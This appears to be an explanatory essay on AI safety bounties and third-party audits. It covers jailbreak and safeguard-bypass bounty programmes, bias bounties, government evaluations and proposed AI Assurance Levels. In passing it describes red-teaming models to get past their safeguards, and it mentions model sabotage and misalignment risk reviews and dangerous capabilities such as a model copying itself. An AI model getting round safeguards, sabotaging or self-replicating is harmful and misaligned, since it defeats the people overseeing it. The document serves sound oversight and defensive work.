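# AI safety bounties and third-party audits: how crowdsourced testing fits with formal assessment of AI systems

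## What safety bounties and AI audits are

An AI safety bounty pays outsiders for finding harmful or unintended behaviour in an AI system. In a third-party audit, an independent body systematically checks an AI company's claims and practices against standards, drawing on information that the public cannot see. Bounties come from software security, and audits come from older industries such as finance and air travel. People propose both for AI because customers, insurers and lawmakers cannot easily check developers' safety claims. These groups therefore lack assurance, which means justified confidence among people outside a company that a claim about safety is true.

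### How a bug bounty works, and what changes with AI

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who find security flaws in a company's software. The company first sets a scope, which defines what they may test and how. It may exclude some websites or forbid tests that disrupt daily business. A researcher who finds a bug reports it with a description, a severity rating and the steps needed to reproduce it. Staff triage the reports, sorting them by validity and urgency, and the company pays for the bugs they confirm. Patrick Levermore cites this process from HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties for other companies, in a 2023 study of AI bounties for the think tank Rethink Priorities. By 2022, the top 22 hackers on HackerOne had each earned more than $1 million.

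CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan. It advises companies to acknowledge a report within a few business days, let the researcher check the fix, and look for other flaws of the same class. The researcher normally waits for the repair before publishing. This is part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies first and publishes after an agreed time. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also includes a deployment phase, because a patch protects nobody until it reaches the systems in use. A company that serves an AI model from its own computers can deploy a fix more easily, because it can change the model for everyone at once.

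Companies can do all of this without paying anyone. A disclosure programme publishes a channel and rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required US federal agencies to open such channels but left bounties optional, noting that money attracts people who would not otherwise look and may also bring in more poor reports. The directive did require a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith. That promise matters because, as *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) recounts, bug bounties grew out of an antagonistic relationship between software vendors and the people who probed their products. The 2026 guidance also warns companies against using non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid testers to reveal findings without permission.

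A safety bounty works like an ordinary bug bounty, except that hunters try to draw bad behaviour out of the AI model itself instead of looking for flaws in the developer's servers and networks. Much of the work concerns safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers separately. An input that gets a model past its safeguards is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Names for these programmes vary. Contests that look for discrimination are called "bias bounties", while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) use the term "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", according to Professional Security.

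A finding is harder to define. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. It uses "incident" for cases where harm, loss or a violation has already occurred. The policy may be implicit, so people can disagree about what violates it. Even a written scope can confuse people. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its reward programme and sends complaints about content to other channels.

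Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and harmful help on the next. A screenshot shows only that something happened once, and staff may be unable to reproduce it even if the report is honest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, built an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that worked about half the time, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Reports also often lack details that a bug report would normally include. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and where the tester was, but most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

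AI systems differ from conventional software most in how they are repaired. A programmer can often find and replace the faulty lines of a program, but a neural network has no specific lines that produce a harmful answer. The developer has to retrain the model or adjust a filter, then check that the change has not made the system refuse harmless requests. For this reason Levermore expected safety bounties to achieve less for AI than bug bounties have for software, and Basilowski (2024), in *How Governments Can Leverage AI Safety Bounties*, also regards AI systems as much harder to fix. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, hold that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and OpenAI took no more than one business day to repair the flaws that CAISI found. Those flaws were partly conventional software bugs, so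 they are weak evidence of how easily other flaws can be fixed. The two positions are also closer than they sound, because a company can block a particular jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers consistently find new jailbreaks.

Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed safety bounties in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wrote that a developer might pay for a finding it cannot yet fix, because accurate documentation of a system's limits is valuable to its users.

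### Four sources of assurance

Bounties add to three kinds of testing already in use. One is self-assessment, in which a company tests an AI system it built. Its staff know the system best and can see all of it, but the company also wants to release the product.

Government evaluation is testing by a public body such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) or CAISI. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The collaboration is voluntary, so evaluators get the access that a company agrees to give, which can be extensive. Burges Salmon reports that for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models trained only to be helpful, as well as the written reasoning of the system that monitors for unsafe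 use. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

A third-party audit covers the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine computing hardware, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) for grading how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

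A safety bounty involves more testers, and more varied ones, than an audit does, but usually gives them less access. Programmes differ in whether anyone may join, whether they run continuously or for a few weeks, and whether testers work with only the public product ("closed box") or also receive code, documents or other help ("open box").

| | Self-assessment | Government evaluation | Third-party audit | Safety bounty |
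|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer's staff and contractors | A public body such as AISI or CAISI | Independent experts | Members of the public, or researchers by invitation |
| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers | Often the company under audit; other models under discussion | The programme's host, for each valid finding or as prizes |
| Access | Potentially everything | What the developer agrees to share, at times including non-public models | Non-public systems, records and staff, under secure terms | Usually the public product; sometimes more for invited testers |
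| When | Throughout development and use | Often before release, sometimes after | At intervals and after major changes, with monitoring in between | Usually after release |
| Product | Test results and decisions about release | Flaws for the developer to fix; knowledge for government | Conclusions on whether claims are true and practices meet standards | Reports of particular flaws |
| Who sees it | The developer; the public sees what it publishes | The developer and the government; the public may see a summary | Directors, executives and sometimes regulators in full; the public in summary | The host and the finder; others if the rules allow publication |

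The audit column describes proposed audits more than existing ones. Brundage and colleagues judge that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

They also distinguish between some terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation measures or analyses a property of a system or of the organisation that runs it, such as how often a model gives harmful help. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Assessment is their general term for either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims so that others can rely on the result. The audits they propose for AI companies include both evaluation and verification.

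Nobody can check a figure about a model's training by chatting with the finished model, so bounty hunters without inside access contribute mostly to evaluation. However, a working jailbreak can refute a claim that a safeguard blocks some kind of request.

Red teaming is a method of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, not a fifth source of assurance. Developers have their own red teams, and AISI red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards. Auditors can attack systems themselves or judge whether a company's red team did its job well, a role that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested. Basilowski describes bounties as a crowdsourced form of red teaming. A company can therefore announce that its model has been red-teamed without disclosing who attacked it, how much they could see, or whether they were free to publish their findings.

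### Where the idea came from

Two articles suggested bounties for AI bias in 2018, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). In April 2020, Brundage and co-authors proposed "bias and safety bounties" in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wrote that people outside a developer had little incentive to look for bias and safety problems and no formal process for reporting them, and that journalists and civil society groups had uncovered much of what the public knew about these problems. The paper recommended that developers run pilot bounties.

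The paper listed several unresolved questions, including how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions, and how to avoid perverse incentives, such as drawing talented people into badly specified tasks. It also noted that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance. It called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, and described audits and bounties as complementary. Brundage was later first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

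Twitter ran what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty from 30 July to 6 August 2021, open to anyone with a HackerOne account (Twitter, 2021). In autumn 2020, users had complained that the tool that cropped pictures for display favoured white faces. One showed that it cut Barack Obama out of a picture that also contained a white politician. The company's own analysis confirmed unequal treatment, and in May 2021 it began to show pictures uncropped. Entrants to the bounty received the model that predicted which part of a picture people would look at, along with the code that made the crop. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty.

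Entrants had to explain the harm they had found and supply code and data that reproduced it. Four judges scored the entries with a rubric that gave more points for harm in ordinary pictures than for harm that required doctored ones, then multiplied the score according to factors such as severity and the number of people affected. Prizes totalled $7,000, half of it for first place. The winner showed that the model tended to favour slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Other prize-winners found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, two of the organisers said that entrants had identified effects on groups that the company's earlier work had not covered, including veterans and people with disabilities. They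 said the rubric was the hardest part to design.

The contest also drew some fair criticism. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harms from AI, objected that awarding points for the number of people affected discourages people from looking into harm to small groups, and that Twitter never published the winners' scores. In *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril thought the contest mostly revealed how powerless regulators were. Kayser-Bril also called the algorithm in the contest relatively unimportant compared with those that ran the timeline and chose the advertisements, which stayed closed.

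The contest is good evidence that outsiders can extend a company's own analysis in a week and for little money, but poor evidence about live commercial models, because Twitter had already published the main flaw and begun to retire the tool, and entrants could rerun the model as often as they liked. Few companies followed Twitter's example. The market research firm Forrester had predicted that many large firms would offer such bounties in 2022, but when Kucenko and colleagues searched in late 2024, they found only five bias bounty programmes, and Twitter was still the only company that had opened its own AI tool to one.

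People still disagree about how much to rely on bounties alongside other sources of assurance. Levermore sees them as a backup to audits that is worth trying, and the NCSC and AISI have said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes could be a useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Brundage and colleagues give priority to audits with inside access, arguing that tests of public products may not reveal the major risks. A more cautious approach has developers run the bounties with vetted testers who sign NDAs, so that working jailbreaks do not spread. Others want reporting channels that are independent of developers, and can cite *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reports. These groups disagree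 about whether outsiders find flaws that staff and auditors miss, how reassuring it is when outsiders find none, who should decide how serious a flaw is, and whether open testing is worth its costs and dangers.

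## The case for bounties as a supplement to audits

Supporters of bounties rarely claim that a crowd can replace an auditor. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Levermore predicted that bounties would yield only a small number of new insights into existing AI systems, but hoped they would also provide public examples of AI going wrong and a way to spot talented testers. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that too many organisations treat bug bounties as a complete solution, when they work better as one layer near the end of a company's security process. The case for adding bounties to an audit rests on how a crowd differs from a hired team.

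### What a crowd can add

People can enter almost anything into a language model, in any language and at great length, so even a large team tests only a tiny share of the possible inputs. More testers cover more of them. Levermore cites Linus's law, a saying from software development that bugs become easy to find once enough people are looking. Adding testers helps less if they all try the same things, so the argument also depends on testers trying different things.

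*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) responds to the criticism that a developer's own red team tends to look for harms the developer has already named, and that its members may be too alike. General lists of harms can also fit poorly with local norms where a system is used. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, held a red-teaming challenge on bias that covered nine countries and languages. An audit firm would struggle to hire a team with that range. Several of the paper's authors work for the two organisations, so they are partly assessing their own projects.

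Opening a contest to everyone does not guarantee winners from varied backgrounds. Four of the five bias bounties that Kucenko and colleagues surveyed were open to the public, yet the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. The task seems to affect who wins. Humane Intelligence ran a contest with the Indian Forest Service on choosing sites for planting trees, and one level required an essay instead of code. The contest's winners included people with backgrounds in ecology and economics.

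Bounty hunters are also paid only if they find a problem, whereas auditors collect a fee either way and, if the developer pays it, have some reason to keep the client happy. Levermore adds that company testers examine their own employer's product, and that other testers may have to judge the work of their peers. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Levermore that avoiding such bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties. Levermore concedes that a company could avoid most of these incentives by hiring an outside red team, though it would get a less varied group of testers.

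Paying bounty hunters for each finding gives them a reason to search hard, but the conflict of interest returns if the developer decides which findings count. Bounties also leave much of an auditor's work undone, because nobody earns one by confirming that a company's records are accurate.

For some systems, a calculation can replace the developer's judgement. Kucenko and colleagues describe a scheme by Globus-Harris and co-authors for predictive models. A hunter submits a group of cases on which the model performs badly, along with a second model that does better on that group. The organiser checks the claim on data held back from the hunters, then merges the improvement into the original model, which lowers errors for the group and overall. The payment can depend on the size of the group and of the improvement, and the organiser can cap the total in advance.

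In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, combining human analysis with automated methods worked better than using algorithms alone. The scheme needs a measurable right answer, which rarely exists for a dangerous conversation, and it cannot correct for people who are missing from the data. Paying more for findings about larger groups also raises the Algorithmic Justice League's objection to Twitter's scoring, that bounty hunters will neglect harm to small groups.

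Developers also keep updating their models, and attackers keep inventing methods, after an audit ends. Levermore therefore wanted public bounties to run continuously after release. Actual programmes are often temporary. All five bias bounties in the survey by Kucenko and colleagues were time-limited contests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge developers to replace one- or two-month programmes for particular products or attacks with programmes that stay open all year.

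Levermore doubted that any single report would make a system much safer. A developer can still learn from a large batch of reports which attacks people find most easily, and so which defences to strengthen first. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which mostly produced more examples of known problems. Developers have to interpret the number of reports about each problem carefully, because bounty hunters concentrate on whatever the rules reward.

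Bounties may also increase the supply of auditors. Kennedy and colleagues write that most people who can carry out expert AI evaluations at scale work for AI developers. A bounty lets an unknown person demonstrate skill without first getting a job in the field. Levermore thought this could justify bounties even if they added little to what other testers find, and Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), tentatively agreed. HackerOne's surveys have repeatedly found that its users care more about learning new skills than about money, and fewer than 1% of its accounts have ever earned a cash prize. These figures support the idea of bounties as training, but they also suggest that there are far fewer productive hunters than sign-ups.

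A US exercise shows how an open contest can produce a smaller, stronger team. In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invited US residents aged 18 or over to attack three language models online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers of a second exercise, held at a three-day security conference, chose its testers from the 30 highest scorers. These testers attacked office software from four owners of AI models and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for red teaming. Being selected for such an event is far from having a career in auditing, but it gives an audit firm more evidence of a tester's ability than a CV does.

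### Levermore's three designs

Levermore proposed three kinds of programme that seemed practical in 2023. The table lists them from left to right in order of expected value for reducing catastrophic risk.

| | Threshold bounty | Judged contest | Trusted testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An evaluation organisation, a new body or a bounty platform | The developer, perhaps with a bounty platform | The developer, perhaps with a bounty platform |
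| What earns a prize | Showing a dangerous capability beyond those that expert evaluators have found | Convincing a panel that a problem deserves attention, or producing behaviour that the developer tried to prevent | A broad range of findings, including those in the other two designs |
| Who may take part | Anyone | Anyone | Vetted testers, by invitation |
| Access | The public interface | The public interface | Extra information or tools |
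| Disclosure | Coordinated; organisers publish whatever they consider safe | Coordinated | Coordinated, or none |
| Largest prize | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| When | Continuously, after release | Continuously, after release | For a limited time, possibly before release |

In the threshold bounty, an independent evaluator first tests a model for dangerous capabilities. Levermore had in mind ARC Evals, which had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself in a virtual environment. The evaluator then publishes a list of behaviours that it would treat as evidence of danger but that nobody has yet got a model to show, and offers prizes to anyone who gets a model to show one. Prizes start at $1,000, and the largest go to the results that safety researchers consider hardest to achieve or most informative. Levermore expected nobody to win a top prize in a trial.

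The evaluator can also set easier targets. Wijk told Levermore that ARC Evals knew of capabilities that existing models had but testers found difficult to demonstrate. Someone who demonstrated one might make a good evaluator, even though the result was not new. The organisers would publish entries by default but withhold details of a directly harmful capability until the developer had retrained the model.

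Combining a bounty with an audit lets each make up for a weakness in the other. When an auditor reports no sign of a dangerous capability, that conclusion is only as reliable as the auditor's attempts to find one. A prize gives outsiders a reason to prove the auditor wrong, and a single successful entry would also reveal the method the auditor missed. The audit gives bounty hunters a specific target and helps explain their failures. Hunters use the public version of the model, so they may fail because it lacks the capability or because a safeguard blocks them. An auditor who can test the model without its safeguards can tell which.

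A specific target also makes a large prize affordable, because an organiser who offered $1 million for anything worrying could face far too many valid claims. People who had run other AI prizes told Levermore that precise criteria attract more talented entrants, who will put in serious time if they know what they need to achieve. Levermore drew the same lesson from a competition in which the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, sought ways to get AI systems to report what they know.

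Precise criteria are hard to write, however, and Levermore accepted that a programme with bad criteria would fail. The evaluator would also have a conflict of interest, because every large payout would cost it money and expose a gap in its own audit. A separate judge could reduce this conflict. An outside organisation could set up the bounty without asking the developer, but hunters might then lose their accounts for breaking the terms of use. Levermore therefore preferred to agree a safe harbour with the developer first, and would go ahead alone only if the developer refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns. Levermore recommended trials before any permanent programme, partly because searching for dangerous capabilities could itself become dangerous as models improve.

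The judged contest is easier to start because the developer does not have to define every harm in advance. The developer sets broad criteria, and a panel picks the winners. Levermore wanted the developer to publish examples with the dangerous details removed, and to test later models against everything entrants had submitted. But skilled people may not spend weeks on work that a panel could reject.

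Gleave suggested a remedy modelled on grant applications. A hunter proposes a problem to investigate, such as whether a model flatters users more or less depending on their apparent gender. The organiser reviews the method and, if the question seems worthwhile, promises a payment for a successful demonstration. The hunter can then decide whether the work is worth doing.

The trusted-tester design comes closest to an audit. A third party would test applicants' skills, check their backgrounds for criminal records and past leaks, and invite about 20 of them to spend a week on a developer's internal systems under an NDA. The design is based on Hack the Pentagon, a bug bounty in which the US Department of Defense let vetted outsiders attack its internal servers. Testers might inspect a neural network's internal activity as it produces an answer, or train the model further to see what it can be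 made to do. They could find problems before release, when the developer can still hold the product back. But the design gives up most of the openness and the large, varied pool of testers that distinguish a bounty from an audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic now run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These programmes combine features of the judged contest and the trusted-tester design. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, each company decides whom to admit, requires an NDA and grades reports against a rubric that hunters cannot see. Because neither company uses an outside evaluator to grade reports, the programmes provide little evidence about how well a threshold bounty would work.

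### Governments as hosts

Levermore also considered who should run a bounty. A government might make the results more credible, improve its own ability to test AI, and claim a better democratic mandate than a company for deciding how much risk is acceptable. But Levermore expected governments to know less about AI safety than developers or independent researchers, and to need extra coordination.

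Basilowski explores this option in more depth, proposing bounties hosted by the government and designed around most of Levermore's key variables. The proposal keeps formal audits and adds bounties as another tool for assessing risk. Basilowski argues that bounties can overcome slow bureaucracy, misaligned incentives and visa problems, all of which hinder knowledge sharing.

An agency that needs outside experts can spend months hiring one or signing a contract with a firm, whereas a bounty needs a single set of rules and then pays for results as they arrive. A developer may not want to look too hard for faults in a product it hopes to sell, and independent experts may have no reason to look for free. A public bounty offers them money for finding faults, and they report to an agency that has no product to protect. Experts who cannot get a visa can still send in reports from abroad.

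Governments have not always used that last advantage. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the US Department of Defense held a bias bounty on a language model in 2024, with a prize pool of $24,000, but admitted only people in the United States. It lowered other barriers by requiring no coding experience and paying $250 to everyone who passed the qualifying stage. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional who won the $9,000 first prize, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. NIST's exercise also admitted only US residents, but Singapore's challenge shows that a government agency can organise testing across borders.

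In late 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute tried a different kind of bounty, offering to pay outsiders who built new tests for evaluators to use on AI systems. Its technical staff reviewed each application. People who reached the second stage received £2,000 for computing costs and were to receive the full bounty once they delivered a satisfactory test. The early payment eased a common problem with bounties, which is that people can spend a lot of time and money on work that earns nothing.

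Kennedy and colleagues add that public exercises can help small companies that build products on other firms' models and cannot afford a red team. A government hosting an exercise would still need access to the system. The Defense Department avoided this problem by using an open-source model. To run a threshold bounty on a leading commercial model, a government would need either a promise from the developer not to ban the hunters or a law protecting them.

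### What a company needs before it opens a bounty

Britain's NCSC and AISI give bounties conditional support. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project of the two agencies from September 2025, examines how far the methods used for software flaws could help with AI safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the agencies drew on the NCSC's disclosure guidance and on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge. They hoped bounties would help keep safeguards effective after release, encourage responsible reporting and let researchers practise their skills.

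The agencies' main condition is that a developer should already manage security and disclosure well, because otherwise staff may mishandle incoming reports. The developer should also review its safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses it finds before launching a programme, so that it doesn't pay outsiders to report what its own staff could have found. The agencies want a clear scope, so that hunters know what counts as success, and they want reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. They suggest unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An identifier could take staff straight to the relevant conversation.

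The agencies also warned that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer, and they expected sorting and managing reports to take considerable effort. A company that skips this work could gain a reputation for openness while the flaws in its model remain.

Josh Kenway and four co-authors had reached a similar conclusion in January 2022, in a report for the Algorithmic Justice League on bounties for algorithmic harms. They reviewed the history of disclosure and interviewed people who run bug bounties, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). They said a company needs staff and procedures to rank, assess and act on reports, which they compared to a digestive system. A few companies had already extended bounties beyond security. Google and Facebook, for example, paid for reports of data abuse, and the games company Rockstar paid for reports of errors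 in the software that flags cheating players. Kenway and his co-authors found no clear best practices among these programmes.

Kenway and co-authors were more critical than Levermore of what bounties offer hunters. They saw many programmes as outsourcing in which pay is uncertain or nonexistent. Under the usual rules, for instance, a person who reports a flaw that someone else has already found gets no reward. They also objected that Twitter had given neither credit nor money to the users who first complained about its cropping tool. They called for fair pay and for serious efforts to recruit people from outside computer science, including advocates for the communities that an algorithm affects.

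The Algorithmic Justice League's findings about bounty platforms weaken the claim that hunters are free of the pressures on auditors. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd depend on the companies whose systems hunters test, and the League concluded that this tends to make them favour those companies' interests, including when they decide whether a report may become public. Companies usually have the right to keep findings secret, so Kenway and co-authors wanted a guarantee of some public disclosure and better legal protection for outside researchers. They also described "adversarial" programmes, which accept reports about companies that never agreed to receive them.

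Levermore shared the concern about secrecy, because hunters who might have posted a jailbreak online could instead submit it privately and never make it public. Levermore therefore proposed announcing a disclosure policy in advance, with publication as the default and a public explanation whenever judges withhold something. The NCSC and AISI listed how public a programme should be among their questions for further research, along with what incentives to offer, how to fix the weaknesses that hunters find, and what else to borrow from cybersecurity. They also asked how companies could work together on attacks that succeed against several models, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where people will use the model. For example, a customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to a company's files might run on the same model, and a bypass that is merely embarrassing in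 the chatbot could be serious in the agent.

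## The case for relying on audits with inside access

A safety bounty can reveal that a model misbehaves, but not whether the company behind it does what it claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argue that this requires auditors with inside access, who can compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. In December 2025, AVERI, METR, RAND and five other groups set up the AI Evaluator Forum, where evaluators agree on shared standards.

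In an appendix on penetration testing, in which experts attack a company's systems with its permission, Brundage and colleagues write that bounties can add continuous scrutiny from a broad pool of researchers. They also note that special access can spoil some tests. For example, to learn whether a company notices misuse spread across several accounts, a tester should look like any other customer, and may need a safe harbour more than extra information. But they reject treating tests of a public product as evidence about the whole company.

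### What users of a public product cannot examine

A company may never release its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2, an internal system that the company rated slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Staff can still use an internal model for code or experiments, so it can do harm even though bounty hunters can't test it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that leaving out internal models also distorts the picture of AI progress. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic's internal models show progress speeding up, but someone who looked only at its public models could think the pace hadn't changed apart from one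 jump.

The risk report also covers how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of AI, how it reviews models before staff may use them, and how it protects model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters, so a bounty on those filters does not test how well the weights are protected. Outsiders also cannot check how much computing power a company used for training, how it handled earlier incidents, or who decided that a model was ready for release.

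A serious gap in an AI company's safeguards can be invisible from outside. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. Bounty hunters attacking the public product during those months would have found the filters switched on. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, so the case does not show that an auditor would have found it sooner.

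Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. A tester may examine the best-behaved of a company's many models, and the company may later change that model's settings, tools or filters. Combining safe components can also create danger, as when a model that behaves well in a chat window gains access to tools and works for hours on its own. A company can also defend its public interface well while leaving its models' weights easy to steal.

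Larger prizes would not solve this, because bounty hunters cannot reach anything outside the product they are allowed to test. Even within that product, failed attacks are weak evidence of security. The paper describes this asymmetry in penetration testing, where an easy break-in proves that defences are weak but a failed one does not prove that a stronger attacker would fail. Auditors' own attacks have the same limit, but auditors can compare the results with records and interviews.

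### What each AI Assurance Level can establish

Two auditors might both report that they found no serious problem, even though one spent a week with a single model and the other spent a year inside the company. The four AI Assurance Levels would indicate how much confidence each report deserves. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

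| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually a few weeks | Months at least | Continuous, over several years | Continuous |
| What the auditor sees | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; selected documents | Also samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, records of decisions, and staff from across the company | Also model weights and any system, decision or employee relevant to safety | Also training data, tamper-evident records and hardware, with short-notice inspections |
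| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of what the company says | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That the hardware supply chain is sound and nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat |
| Typical conclusion | "We found no evidence that this system can do X" | The company's test results hold up on repetition, and it followed its own rules for release | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company is keeping to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
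| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable, with pilots complete | Early to mid-2026, given investment | Possibly early 2027, given investment | Possibly late 2027, given investment |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious mismatch between a company's policies and its documents, but would probably miss deliberate concealment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has been counted among the first audits at this level. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. It gave METR drafts of the argument with and without redactions, so METR could tell the public whether the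 redactions were reasonable.

At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases conclusions on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the tested model is the one customers use, and compares written policies with what staff did. These checks can expose carelessness or a habit of reporting only favourable results. The auditor could still miss a secret training run, since the audit covers only part of the company.

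AAL-3 gives the auditor access to the whole company, but the auditor still has to determine whether anything is missing. For instance, an employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for computing power, so that a large unexplained gap would point to a hidden training run. They also suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal unrecorded computing power or theft, so their strictest audits would include a bounty for insiders.

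They intend AAL-4 for cases such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that the evidence an auditor needs often contains trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they still need too much computing power for use at scale. The software group OpenMined has tested secure evaluations with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small systems outside commercial use.

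For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every company whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these companies.

### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, supports outside assessment that leaves developers in charge. In its account of members' practices, third parties can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests, checking that the tests measure what they should, or reviewing the reasoning from results to a decision. They can also use their own methods, including attacks on safeguards, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

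The forum describes this work as a complement to internal safety processes and does not cover broader AI auditing. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company and to be able to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. The two approaches would therefore differ most in practice when an assessor wants to examine something the developer considers irrelevant.

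The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its own methods have limits. Documents describe how a safeguard should work, and reviewers who only read them are less likely than dedicated attackers to find new ways around it. It may also be impossible to repeat a test exactly, because models answer partly at random and companies may be unable to share the necessary technology securely. These limits are a reason to combine document review with attacks on the system, including attacks by bounty hunters.

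### What inside access has revealed

The joint work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest example of inside access leading to repairs. CAISI found flaws that OpenAI fixed within one business day. AISI says both companies gave the agencies non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI could also read the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, which can help testers understand why an attack got through.

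AISI says the access improved its evaluations, but nobody appears to have run the same tests without it, so it is hard to say how many of the agencies' findings ordinary users would have missed. The work was also narrower than an audit, because the agencies looked for vulnerabilities to fix and did not check how the companies make safety decisions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to what Brundage and colleagues want. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment very low in February and low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively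 lightweight.

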